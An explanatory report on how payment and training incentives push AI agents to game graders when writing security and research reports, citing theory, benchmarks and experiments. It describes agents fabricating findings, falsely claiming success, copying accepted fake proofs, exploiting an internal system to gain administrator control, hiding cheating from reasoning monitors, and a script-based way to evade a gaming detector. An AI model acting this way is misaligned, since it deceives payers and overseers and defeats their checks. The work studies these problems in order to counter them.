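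Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers agents that can vary their behaviour continuously, for example by mixing actions in any proportion. For such agents, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. In part of the argument, an agent tosses a weighted coin to choose between the best and worst policies. For any third policy, some weight makes this mixture exactly as good. If that weight differs between the true reward and the proxy, then at a weight halfway between the two, one reward ranks the mixture above the third policy and the other ranks it below.

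A payer therefore can't leave some of its wishes out of the payment and still be certain that a higher score never means a worse result. The theorem still applies if the payer considers only policies that score well on the proxy. The exception is a finite set of policies, for which some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, though it may be too crude to be useful. A payer could move toward a finite set by replacing free-form reports with a fixed menu of tests that run on its own machines.

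The theorem doesn't predict that gaming will happen. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no agent would ever find that pair. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that would earn no reward for solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite a study by Pan and colleagues that found reward hacking in five of nine settings with deliberately flawed proxies.

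*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to apply. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses essentially this test to prove that its corrected reward is not hackable. For a payer, the natural base policy is what reporters did before the payment existed. If reports are now less useful, after subtracting the cost of reviewing them, the scheme has failed the test, whether or not anyone intended to cheat.

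### How much selection a grader can stand

An operator can generate many drafts with an agent and file the one that an automatic grader scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this kind of selection affects quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* defined true quality by the scores of a large "gold" reward model, which is a model that scores answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The paper trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised answers against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

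At first the gold score rose with the proxy score. With enough optimisation it fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary output. The gold scores fitted two curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation and β reflects how quickly that benefit erodes. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

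If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of ten drafts improves quality by 0.83. The improvement peaks at 1.0 with about 150 drafts and drops to 0.66 at 60,000. These values of α and β are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues did test selection from up to 60,000 answers. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for the larger numbers.

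Larger proxy models and more training data both helped. A proxy needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) didn't make the over-optimisation noticeably worse. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't improve the trade-off, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family that answered single prompts, so its numbers are weak evidence about current agents that spend hours using tools. It also used a model in place of human judgement throughout. The shape of the curve is more useful than its coefficients. Selecting reports by an imperfect grader's scores can improve them at first, but too much selection can make them worse while their scores keep rising.

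Gao and colleagues noted that simple, normally distributed error could not explain the fall, because quality would then keep rising with the score. A later paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offers heavy-tailed errors as one possible explanation. *Correlated Proxies* defines hacking as starting later, when quality falls below its starting level rather than when it begins to decline from its peak. With the illustrative numbers, an operator would have to choose among about 24 million drafts to reach that point. A payer may reasonably care about the peak too, since every draft past it costs money and makes the result worse.

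### Ranking what will suffer

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, bring the multitask model to AI agents and try to predict which parts of a task an agent will neglect. Their paper rests on five assumptions, which they call axioms:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
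4. The agent has limited effort to spend.
5. Tools interact, so each new tool can create problems in combination with those already present.

They then suppose that the evaluation drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour, while the payer's real wishes, as far as training has instilled them, drive the rest. If dimension i matters to the payer with weight w and the evaluation rewards it with weight r, its distortion index is

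D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ).

For a dimension that the evaluation misses, r is zero and D is 1 − λ, the lowest value possible.

Wang and Huang use the first four assumptions and some standard conditions on how effort produces quality to prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the payer would want, and usually puts in less. They also prove that the payer is worse off than under the ideal division of effort. These results are close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown, but the index is new and needs careful reading.

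In this example, three dimensions matter equally to the payer: truth, impressive severity where the flaw deserves it, and help with the patch. The evaluation gives truth a weight of 1.4, severity a weight of 5, and help with the patch a weight of 0, and λ is 0.5. If quality in each dimension grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort as follows.

| Dimension | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Agent's share |
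|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.2 | 33% | 13% |
| Severity | 3.0 | 33% | 84% |
| Patch help | 0.5 | 33% | 2% |

Wang and Huang state that a measured dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort. In this example, truth has an index of 1.2 but gets far too little effort because the payment rewards severity much more. Their ranking of dimensions by index also holds only when the payer values the dimensions equally. A payer can still use the index to spot large imbalances, but a value above 1 doesn't guarantee that a dimension will get enough effort.

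The title's claim about finite evaluation is also too strong. A single score that weighted every aspect of quality exactly as the payer does would create no distortion, although Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score loses the most information because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. The distortion comes from a reviewer who can't see some aspects of quality or weighs them wrongly. Expanding a grading form from one number to twenty won't help if all twenty leave out the same aspect of quality.

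Wang and Huang's result about tools depends on the fifth assumption. If every pair of tools can interact, a payer with ten tools to evaluate has at least 55 things to check, made up of the ten tools and their 45 pairings. With a hundred tools, there are at least 5,050. Three checks per tool would cover 55% of that minimum for ten tools, but only 6% for a hundred. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

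The paper then claims that distortion grows too, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that distortion always increases as coverage falls, while the paper's earlier result shows only that some distortion exists at any given level of coverage. Most of the 4,950 pairings might hardly matter. The paper sensibly proposes testing the claim by giving the same model more tools and measuring whether quality falls on the dimensions that nobody evaluates.

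Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that beyond this point greater capability may leave the payer worse off. An agent paid for reports might, for example, bury a weak claim under so much technical detail that the reviewer gives up. Wang and Huang offer a partial argument but have not proved that such a threshold exists in general. curl's experience in 2026 doesn't suggest that it had reached one, since its rate of confirmed reports recovered as the tools improved.

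Wang and Huang's recommended procedure holds up fairly well against these objections. The payer lists the dimensions of quality, estimates how much each one matters, and measures how much the evaluation rewards each. When the evaluator is a person or a closed system, the last step requires an experiment. The payer could take old reports, make copies that differ only in length, polish or claimed severity, and have different reviewers grade the versions. If a higher severity label alone raises the grade, severity belongs on the second list, regardless of the rules.

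### When filers fear staying silent

A payer can also get too many reports by penalising failures to report. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem in banks, which must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering. A bank faces a fine for failing to report a transaction that the authorities later prosecute, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

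In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receive an imperfect warning sign. Suppose 5% of transactions are laundering and the sign is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions with a warning, it reports 14% of all transactions, and 32% of those reports are correct. If it reports everything, only 5% are correct, and the authorities learn nothing new.

The fine therefore has to be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile but low enough that the bank doesn't report transactions that show no warning signs. Suppose monitoring costs $100 per transaction, filing a report costs $50, and the authorities uncover 1% of the laundering that banks don't report. Fines between about $238,000 and $860,000 produce the right behaviour. Above that range, the bank reports even innocent-looking transactions, because the small chance that one is laundering justifies spending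 $50 on a report.

Now let the filing cost fall to $1. The bank still needs a fine of about $223,000 before it will monitor, but it starts reporting everything at about $17,000. No fine works any more. In general, a workable fine exists only if

m ≤ c(1 − a)(2s − 1)/(1 − s),

where m is the cost of monitoring, c the cost of filing, a the share of transactions that are laundering, and s the accuracy of the warning. With these figures, monitoring can cost at most 7.6 times as much as filing.

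The same thing could happen to a security firm that is contractually fined for every flaw its agent misses, or to an agent whose training score penalises missed flaws but not false alarms. Once the agent can write a report for a few cents, reporting every suspicious line is safest. Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report, which would restore some of the cost that had made filers selective. He also reaches the odd-looking conclusion that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities would then investigate more, an unreported crime would be more likely to be discovered, and a smaller fine would be enough.

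His evidence from the United States fits the theory but doesn't prove it. FinCEN is the agency that receives the reports, and its fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These are national totals from a period that included the September 2001 attacks, so other changes in law enforcement could account for much of the pattern.

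*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data, comparing Italian banks before and after inspections with banks that inspectors did not visit over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is evidence that extra pressure doesn't always produce junk, which is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a limit and ruins it only beyond that. A payer who raises a penalty for missed flaws can look for the limit by checking whether confirmed reports increase along with the total.

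## How training an AI to write reports can teach it to game the grader

A model that learns in training to file needless reports keeps doing so afterwards, whereas a bank that files them to avoid a fine can stop as soon as the fine changes.

### How a score becomes a habit

Suppose a developer wants a model to write security reports. Reinforcement learning typically works like this:

1. The model reads some code and writes several reports about it. The reports differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
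2. A grader scores each report. The grader may be a person, another model, or a model applying a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that piece of code.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average reports more likely and the others less likely.

The developer repeats these steps many thousands of times. The score covers a whole report and doesn't show which sentences raised it. If the highest-scoring report describes one real flaw and three invented ones, the adjustment reinforces all four.

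People are too slow to score every draft, so developers often collect human ratings of a sample and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model then scores the drafts, and any quirks it picked up in training affect the scores. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless case. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it began to mention these creatures more often, and so did further models that OpenAI trained on some of their output. Confident but false findings are much harder for users to notice than extra goblins.

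Even a small difference in the grader's scores can change a model a lot. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each report by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose 2% of the original drafts contain an invented finding, the grader gives those drafts 0.2 points more than the rest, and β is 0.05. The odds of an invented finding rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so 53% of the trained model's drafts contain one. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, but it moves the model in the same direction.

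### What a grader rewards when it can't check the claims

Suppose a developer trains an agent to write research reports. A model grades each report with a rubric: two points for a specific answer, one for each cited source (up to three), two for a clear recommendation, and one for discussing limitations. The agent has to find out what share of small firms a certain software flaw affected. It finds two surveys, but neither covered small firms.

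A report that admits neither survey contains the figure cites two sources and discusses a limitation, so it earns three points. Another report claims the figure is 38%, adds a loosely related third source, recommends immediate action, and ends with a stock paragraph on limitations, so it earns all eight. A grader that reads only the report can't tell that the 38% isn't in either survey. A criterion that figures must match their sources would help only if the grader opened the sources.

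Security reports have the same problem. If the grader can't test the claimed flaws, each invented finding raises the score as much as a real one. Longer reports score well because they have room for more findings, and confident ones do too if the grader mistakes confidence for evidence.

AI graders do seem to make that mistake. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) cites a study by Advani and colleagues that tested whether AI judges could spot agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. The judges gave too much weight to confident language, and no set-up scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

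Human graders also miss many problems. OpenAI researchers ran an AI critic on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", and asked second reviewers to check the answers in which it reported a problem. The reviewers agreed in 24% of those cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures cover different selections of answers, and some reviewers may have given a lower rating because the critique was fluent. But many of the original ratings must have been too generous, and those ratings were used to train ChatGPT.

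A model can also learn to put the grader ahead of the user. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems, trained the model o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

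### A critic that found more bugs and invented more

The AI critic in the "flawless" test was CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained to write bug reports on code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The experiment is still useful because it assigned an explicit value to each finding.

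The graders were contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience, and they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. To give them something to check, the researchers first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working code and write down what they had done. These contractors were also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

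The same contractor then ranked three AI critiques alongside the written description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor recorded whether it caught the known bug, whether it contained a trivial complaint or a fake problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. When they left out the code with inserted bugs, the resulting critics did far worse in automated tests.

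CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. On code with naturally occurring bugs, graders preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But its critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. Contractors who edited its drafts reduced the number further, though not to the human level.

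CriticGPT also exaggerated. In one published sample, it correctly spotted a way around a restriction on which files a program could open, but then warned that opening a file in read mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities". Two years later, curl's AI scanner made the same kind of mistake when it labelled ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported. Their search procedure repeatedly made the model start another comment, producing 28 candidate critiques, and kept the one with the highest value of

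reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

The bonus works like a reward for each finding. Four settings of the bonus produced critiques that criticised an average of two, three, four and five passages. With a larger bonus, CriticGPT caught more real bugs but also invented more. The researchers could choose any point on this trade-off, but they did not know which was best for training other models, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection for each setting.

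Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off than any setting of the bonus did, because they could delete comments they judged wrong. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones.

Finding more bugs did not always help people reach the right verdict. In a separate test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4’s mistakes with GPT-4* adds that CriticGPT trained on short answers, and that supervising agents on long tasks would need other methods.

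### How often current agents game their scores

An agent that works for hours has more ways to game a score than a critic that writes comments. It can copy an answer, tamper with a test, or report success on work it never finished. Rogero concludes that models now cheat in more elaborate ways than they did in early 2025, and that they often write down plans to fool the grader. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. The software firm Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception instead. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

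Rogero also describes how developers can unknowingly reward cheating. For over two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system to pass messages to each other, and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The models were in training throughout, so any higher scores they earned this way would have strengthened the behaviour.

According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks, so a developer who tested such a model only with short questions would have missed it. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better, though nobody fully understands why. Later work found cases where it failed.

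Sediqin and colleagues measured gaming in eight agents that ran on the same software. The agents were tested on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 108 professional tasks from 11 fields, and the researchers could rerun the automatic grading on 97 of those tasks. They counted a run as gamed if the agent produced a correct answer value with no traceable work behind it. They separately counted a false claim of success when the regraded outcome or the saved output contradicted the agent's final message.

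| Agent's model | Gamed runs, of 97 | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 (6%) | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 (10%) | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 (13%) | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (14%) | 55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 (26%) | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 (39%) | 35 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 (43%) | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (51%) | 40 |

The two columns aren't closely correlated. Sonnet 4.6 seldom gamed its answers but made more false claims than any other agent. About half of these were milder overclaims, such as reporting that every check had passed when its own numbers fell short.

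The benchmark's tasks range from pricing a stock option to annotating genetic variants. The results are not split by type of deliverable, so we can't treat the gaming rates as rates for written reports. False claims are more relevant here, because an agent's final message is a short report on its own work.

To detect gaming, a program first traced each answer value to the commands the agent had run and the files it had read. If the trace was inconclusive, GPT-5.5 judged the case three times, and a verdict of gaming required two votes. The researchers checked all 63 gaming verdicts for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and agreed with every one. They also tested the method by planting correct answers in runs that had passed the check. It flagged 36 of the 38 answers that had no supporting work, but only 2 of the 45 that a script had written. An agent could therefore evade the check by putting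 its invented number in a script and running it.

The word "gamed" is also sometimes harsher than the evidence supports. Most of the verdicts concern values that the agent wrote down without a recorded calculation, yet an invented number is seldom right. Some of those values probably came from memory, a lucky guess, or reasoning that the log didn't capture. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts don't establish intent. The distinction may matter little to a payer, since an answer with no visible work is hard to trust either way.

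The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Models gamed only 5% to 12% of runs on Terminal-Bench, which tests the final state of a computer system and offers few answer values to copy. There is also some evidence from this benchmark that newer models are less likely to claim success after failing. GPT-5.6 Sol claimed success in 63% of its failed runs, compared with 31% for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. The rate also fell from 47% for Opus 5 to 25% for Opus 5.5, though that difference could be chance.

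### Learning to cheat from accepted work

An agent can also learn what a grader accepts by reading work that has already passed. The Google DeepMind paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* reports that this happened during a study of how agents collaborate, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*. In the study, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures, some of which nobody had ever proved. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately, and browse a library of every accepted proof. They were told that the grader would detect any cheating and give it no credit.

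The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that, under the rules, each problem closed for good once an agent had submitted an accepted proof.

The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it pass off unproved statements as proofs. The system added the fake proofs to the library, where other agents studied and copied them. Within 27 minutes they had "solved" the other 34 problems.

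Nine agents used the flaw despite their instructions. Five more refused at first and then joined in, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed. The 14 that cheated were 37% of the agents that knew about the flaw, a more worrying figure than the 14% in The Next Web's headline.

The five converts had seen others win by cheating. One wrote that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff", since the grader kept accepting fake proofs. Others had worked on genuine proofs before a rival closed the problem with a fake one. Bug bounties that pay only for the first valid report create similar pressure, because an operator who checks each draft may lose the payment to one who doesn't.

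One objector audited the library and privately warned three other agents that the fake proofs contained no mathematics. Another confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems, and several proposed fixes for the grader. These objections changed nothing, because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel during the run and the agents had no way to remove or dispute a fake proof.

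The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs. The exact percentages still deserve little weight, because the agents were copies of one model and influenced each other, so they aren't 100 separate observations.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the possible causes one at a time. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with no further training. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task properly.

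Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When a single sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The second group also believed they were in a team, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, it suggests that an agent may cheat more just because it knows how the payer decides what to accept, even when nobody offers it money.

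Catching cheats does not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI code reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, though code written to fit one faulty test is easier to recognise than a plausible false claim in a report. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method, and in these tasks no honest method could pass.

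Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had overturned the mistaken acceptance and penalised the cheat. When an honest teammate warned about a cheat that the record had not yet labelled, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, so the problem isn't inevitable. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid studied only programming tasks, and planted the first cheat in most of them, but an archive of paid reports could affect report-writing agents similarly. If a payer publishes its accepted reports, it should mark any it later finds to be false.

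### Rewarding "not sure" and penalising false claims

The obvious way to discourage invented findings is to deduct points for them. Suppose a true claim earns one point, "not sure" earns nothing, and a false claim loses L points. If a model assigns a claim probability p of being true, its expected score for making the claim is p − (1 − p)L. This is better than the zero for "not sure" only if p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% when L is 1 and 90% when L is 9.

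This works only if the grader recognises false claims. If it catches a share v of them and gives the rest full credit, the expected score becomes

1 − (1 − p)v(1 + L),

and making the claim pays whenever p is above 1 − 1/(v(1 + L)). With a penalty of one point and a grader that catches 10% of false claims, this threshold is below zero. Every claim then pays, including one the model knows to be false. To deter claims that are less than 50% likely, the penalty would have to be 19 points.

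The developer could reward "not sure" instead. With the same weak grader and a one-point penalty, "not sure" would have to earn 0.9 points to deter the same claims. But the model could then earn nearly as much by always answering "not sure" without investigating as by finding real flaws. Improving the grader is better than either change. If it caught half of the false claims, a three-point penalty would be enough.

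CriticGPT shows both a benefit and a drawback of scoring for accuracy. The researchers told graders to favour accurate critiques and mark down trivial complaints. Before the researchers added the search procedure, training on those ratings produced a cautious critic that made a higher proportion of true claims but found fewer bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. It also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Most of its training code contained a known bug, so it had little practice at recognising code with no bugs to report. A developer could add code that experts had searched thoroughly without finding a flaw, and reward the model for reporting none.

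Penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch plans to cheat. Rogero warns that when developers make the monitor's verdict part of the training score, models can learn to keep cheating while removing the evidence from their reasoning. Developers can then no longer rely on the monitor to catch cheating. Penalising a false claim in the finished report is less risky if the grader has tested the claim itself, because hiding the reasoning doesn't make the claim true. Developers could also train the grader alongside the model that writes the reports.

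### Scoring a separate confession

In 2025, OpenAI tried rewarding a model for admitting its misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* defines a confession as a second output, separate from the main answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model reports how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners, and what it was unsure about. The confession's score depends only on its honesty. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* says that OpenAI added this step to GPT-5's reinforcement learning 25% of the time. In those cases, GPT-5 performed a task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. The training did not reward the task itself.

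OpenAI compares the method to an anonymous tip line, except that a model that confesses keeps the reward for its original misbehaviour. Letting it keep the reward removes the reason to lie. Suppose cheating earned one point on the main task, an honest confession earns h points, and the grader catches a share v of dishonest confessions. If confessing forfeits the point from cheating, the model gets h for confessing and an average of 1 + (1 − v)h for lying, so confessing scores higher only if vh is greater than 1. If the model keeps the point, confessing earns 1 + h, which is more than lying earns as long as the grader catches some lies.

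A confession can also be easier to check than the report it accompanies. An expert may need hours to decide whether a claimed flaw is real, but a grader should be able to tell from the agent's log whether it ran the test it described.

There is some reason to ask agents explicitly to confess. Of the 136 gaming verdicts in the main study by Sediqin and colleagues, which covered five of the eight agents, only four rested on the agent's own admission. In one of the four, the agent said it couldn't run the required software and had constructed results to look like its output. That admission would have been very useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for the work.

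OpenAI hypothesized that this training produces honest confessions. Even if that is right, the model still earns its reward for cheating, so confessions reveal the cheating but don't discourage it. They also can't expose an honest mistake, because an agent that believes a non-existent flaw is real has nothing to confess, though it might report that it was unsure.

The method is harder to use in a bounty, where the operator decides what to submit. If payers rejected every report that came with an embarrassing confession, operators would delete the confessions. If operators then trained their agents on which reports earned money, an agent that confessed honestly would once again lose its reward.

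## Deciding what proof a report must carry before it is paid

The payer decides what a report must contain to qualify for payment, regardless of what an operator deletes from an agent's output. Demanding more proof keeps out more false reports, but it also requires more work from honest filers and excludes some true reports.

### From plausible text to an independent result

The table sets out the main options, from weakest to strongest.

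| Proof demanded | Work for the filer | Work for the payer | False reports that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible text | Almost none with an agent | An expert investigates from scratch | Any that the expert fails to refute |
| Cited evidence, such as lines of code | Little, since an agent can easily cite real lines | Open each citation and judge whether it supports the claim | Misread sources, or unsafe-looking code that a check elsewhere makes safe |
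| Steps to reproduce | Little to write them, more to try them | Set up the product and follow the steps by hand | Invented steps that nobody follows, or real behaviour that harms no one |
| A proof of concept the payer can run | Build and test a demonstration | Run it on an isolated machine and interpret the result | Demonstrations against a rigged set-up, or harmless behaviour with an alarming label |
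| A result the payer regenerates | Hand over the code, data and settings | Repeat the work, sometimes at full cost | Correct results that don't support the conclusion |

The payer saves the most by replacing written steps with something a machine can run. An agent can attach a script it has never tried, just as it can invent steps. But a machine can reject a broken script for a few cents, while a person might spend an afternoon trying to follow invented steps.

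A working demonstration costs the filer much more to produce than text does. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems competed for prizes by finding flaws in real software, submitting inputs that triggered them, and writing patches. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. This isn't a price per report, because a task could yield several findings or none, and costs may have changed since the final in 2025. If a report did cost $152 to produce, a filer seeking a $500 bounty would need about a 30% chance of acceptance to break even, compared with 0.2% if the report cost $1.

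The proof required should also depend on the claim. A complaint about a misleading sentence in a manual needs only to quote the sentence, and it would be unreasonable to require a script.

### One report through the whole check

Suppose a web service unpacks archives that its customers upload. In a report, the operator's agent claims that a specially built archive can overwrite files outside the customer's own folder, attaches a script, and labels the flaw critical.

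The reviewer first runs the script against a clean copy of the current release, on an isolated machine because a stranger wrote the script. One failed run isn't enough to reject the script. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the AI Cyber Challenge final, describes a flaw that crashed the program only on the second execution. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some entrants tested theirs only once and discarded valid proofs.

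Even if this script works every time, the reviewer has to find out which code it attacked. It might call the service's real unpacking code, or it might contain its own copy of that code with a safety check missing. The competition had a similar problem with harnesses, the small test programs that feed input to the code under examination. Under the scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), an input had to demonstrate a problem in the product's source code, and one that broke only the harness earned nothing.

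The script attacks the real code, so the reviewer asks whether the attacker gained any power they lacked before. If only administrators can upload archives, and they can already overwrite every file, the report describes odd behaviour but no vulnerability. GitHub rejects many reports for similar reasons. For example, code in a repository may run on the computer of a user who downloads it, but GitHub treats the download as the user's decision to trust that code. In the actual archive case, any customer can overwrite another customer's files, which crosses a security boundary.

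The flaw must also be new. Searching old reports for similar wording helps, but running the script against a version that contains the fix for an earlier report is more informative. If that fix stops the attack, the two reports probably share a cause. Separate flaws can also be mistaken for duplicates. The competition included five overflows in one large function that differed only by line number, and some entrants' tools failed to separate them. The organisers counted five vulnerabilities, though some entrants fixed all of them with one patch. A bounty programme should decide in advance whether it would pay once or five times in such a case, because otherwise an operator can earn more by splitting one finding into several reports.

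The reviewer still has to judge severity. The reviewer finds that the attack works only if the service has an optional setting switched on and the attacker has a customer account. The script proves what an attacker can do under those conditions, but not how many installations meet them. If few do, and the reviewer lowers the rating from critical to medium, the public bounty would fall from $10,000 to $2,000 under the fixed prices in GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026).

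A reviewer needn't follow this order. Suppose a duplicate search takes five minutes and judging the security boundary takes thirty, and each would independently reject 30% of reports. For 100 reports, judging the boundary first takes 3,350 minutes. Searching for duplicates first takes 2,600, which saves over twelve hours and leads to the same decisions.

### GitHub's rule and the leaked keys

In May 2026, GitHub began to enforce much of this before review. GitHub's *Raising the bar* requires "a working proof of concept with demonstrated security impact". GitHub considers a report incomplete if it claims that something could cause harm without showing that it does. Filers may use AI, but they must verify its output themselves. GitHub also asks for short reports, because long ones make the finding hard to spot. For minor findings that lead to a fix, it gives merchandise instead of money.

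The rule alone did not solve the problem. GitHub's queue was still growing in July, when it added a limit on submissions from people without a track record. Some of the growth came from established researchers working faster, so a longer queue doesn't prove that filers ignored the rule. Neither announcement gives the share of reports that were confirmed, which would have helped show whether the reports had improved.

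Requiring proof can also exclude true reports. Oyama and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials, which complained that triagers had closed its reports of leaked private keys as "informative", meaning acknowledged but unpaid. The triagers wanted proof of exploitation, which GitGuardian could have supplied only by carrying out an attack. NHI Mgmt Group's *Bug bounty programs can hide secret leak reports and delay response* points out that the leaked credential can remain usable while nobody fixes the problem.

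GitGuardian's objection is sound, though the company sells a service for this problem and its complaint doesn't show how often such rejections happen. A key's owner can look up whether it still works and what it opens without breaking into anything, whereas the filer has to use the key to find out. In such cases the payer should accept the key and its location as enough evidence, then do the rest of the check itself.

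Oyama and colleagues also modelled what happens when researchers must do more before they file a report. Only honest researchers face this extra work, so fewer of them search and attackers find more of the flaws first. In the main example, raising the cost of participation by about a third reduces the number of expert researchers from 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs the software maker nothing, its total costs then rise by 9%, because the damage from attacks outweighs the savings on bounties. If reviewing is expensive enough, its total costs fall.

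These figures come from chosen inputs, and the model contains no worthless reports, so it omits the main benefit of demanding proof. It also assumes the bounty stays fixed. If the software maker can adjust its bounty freely, the extra cost never helps it in the main example, because it could reduce the number of researchers by paying less.

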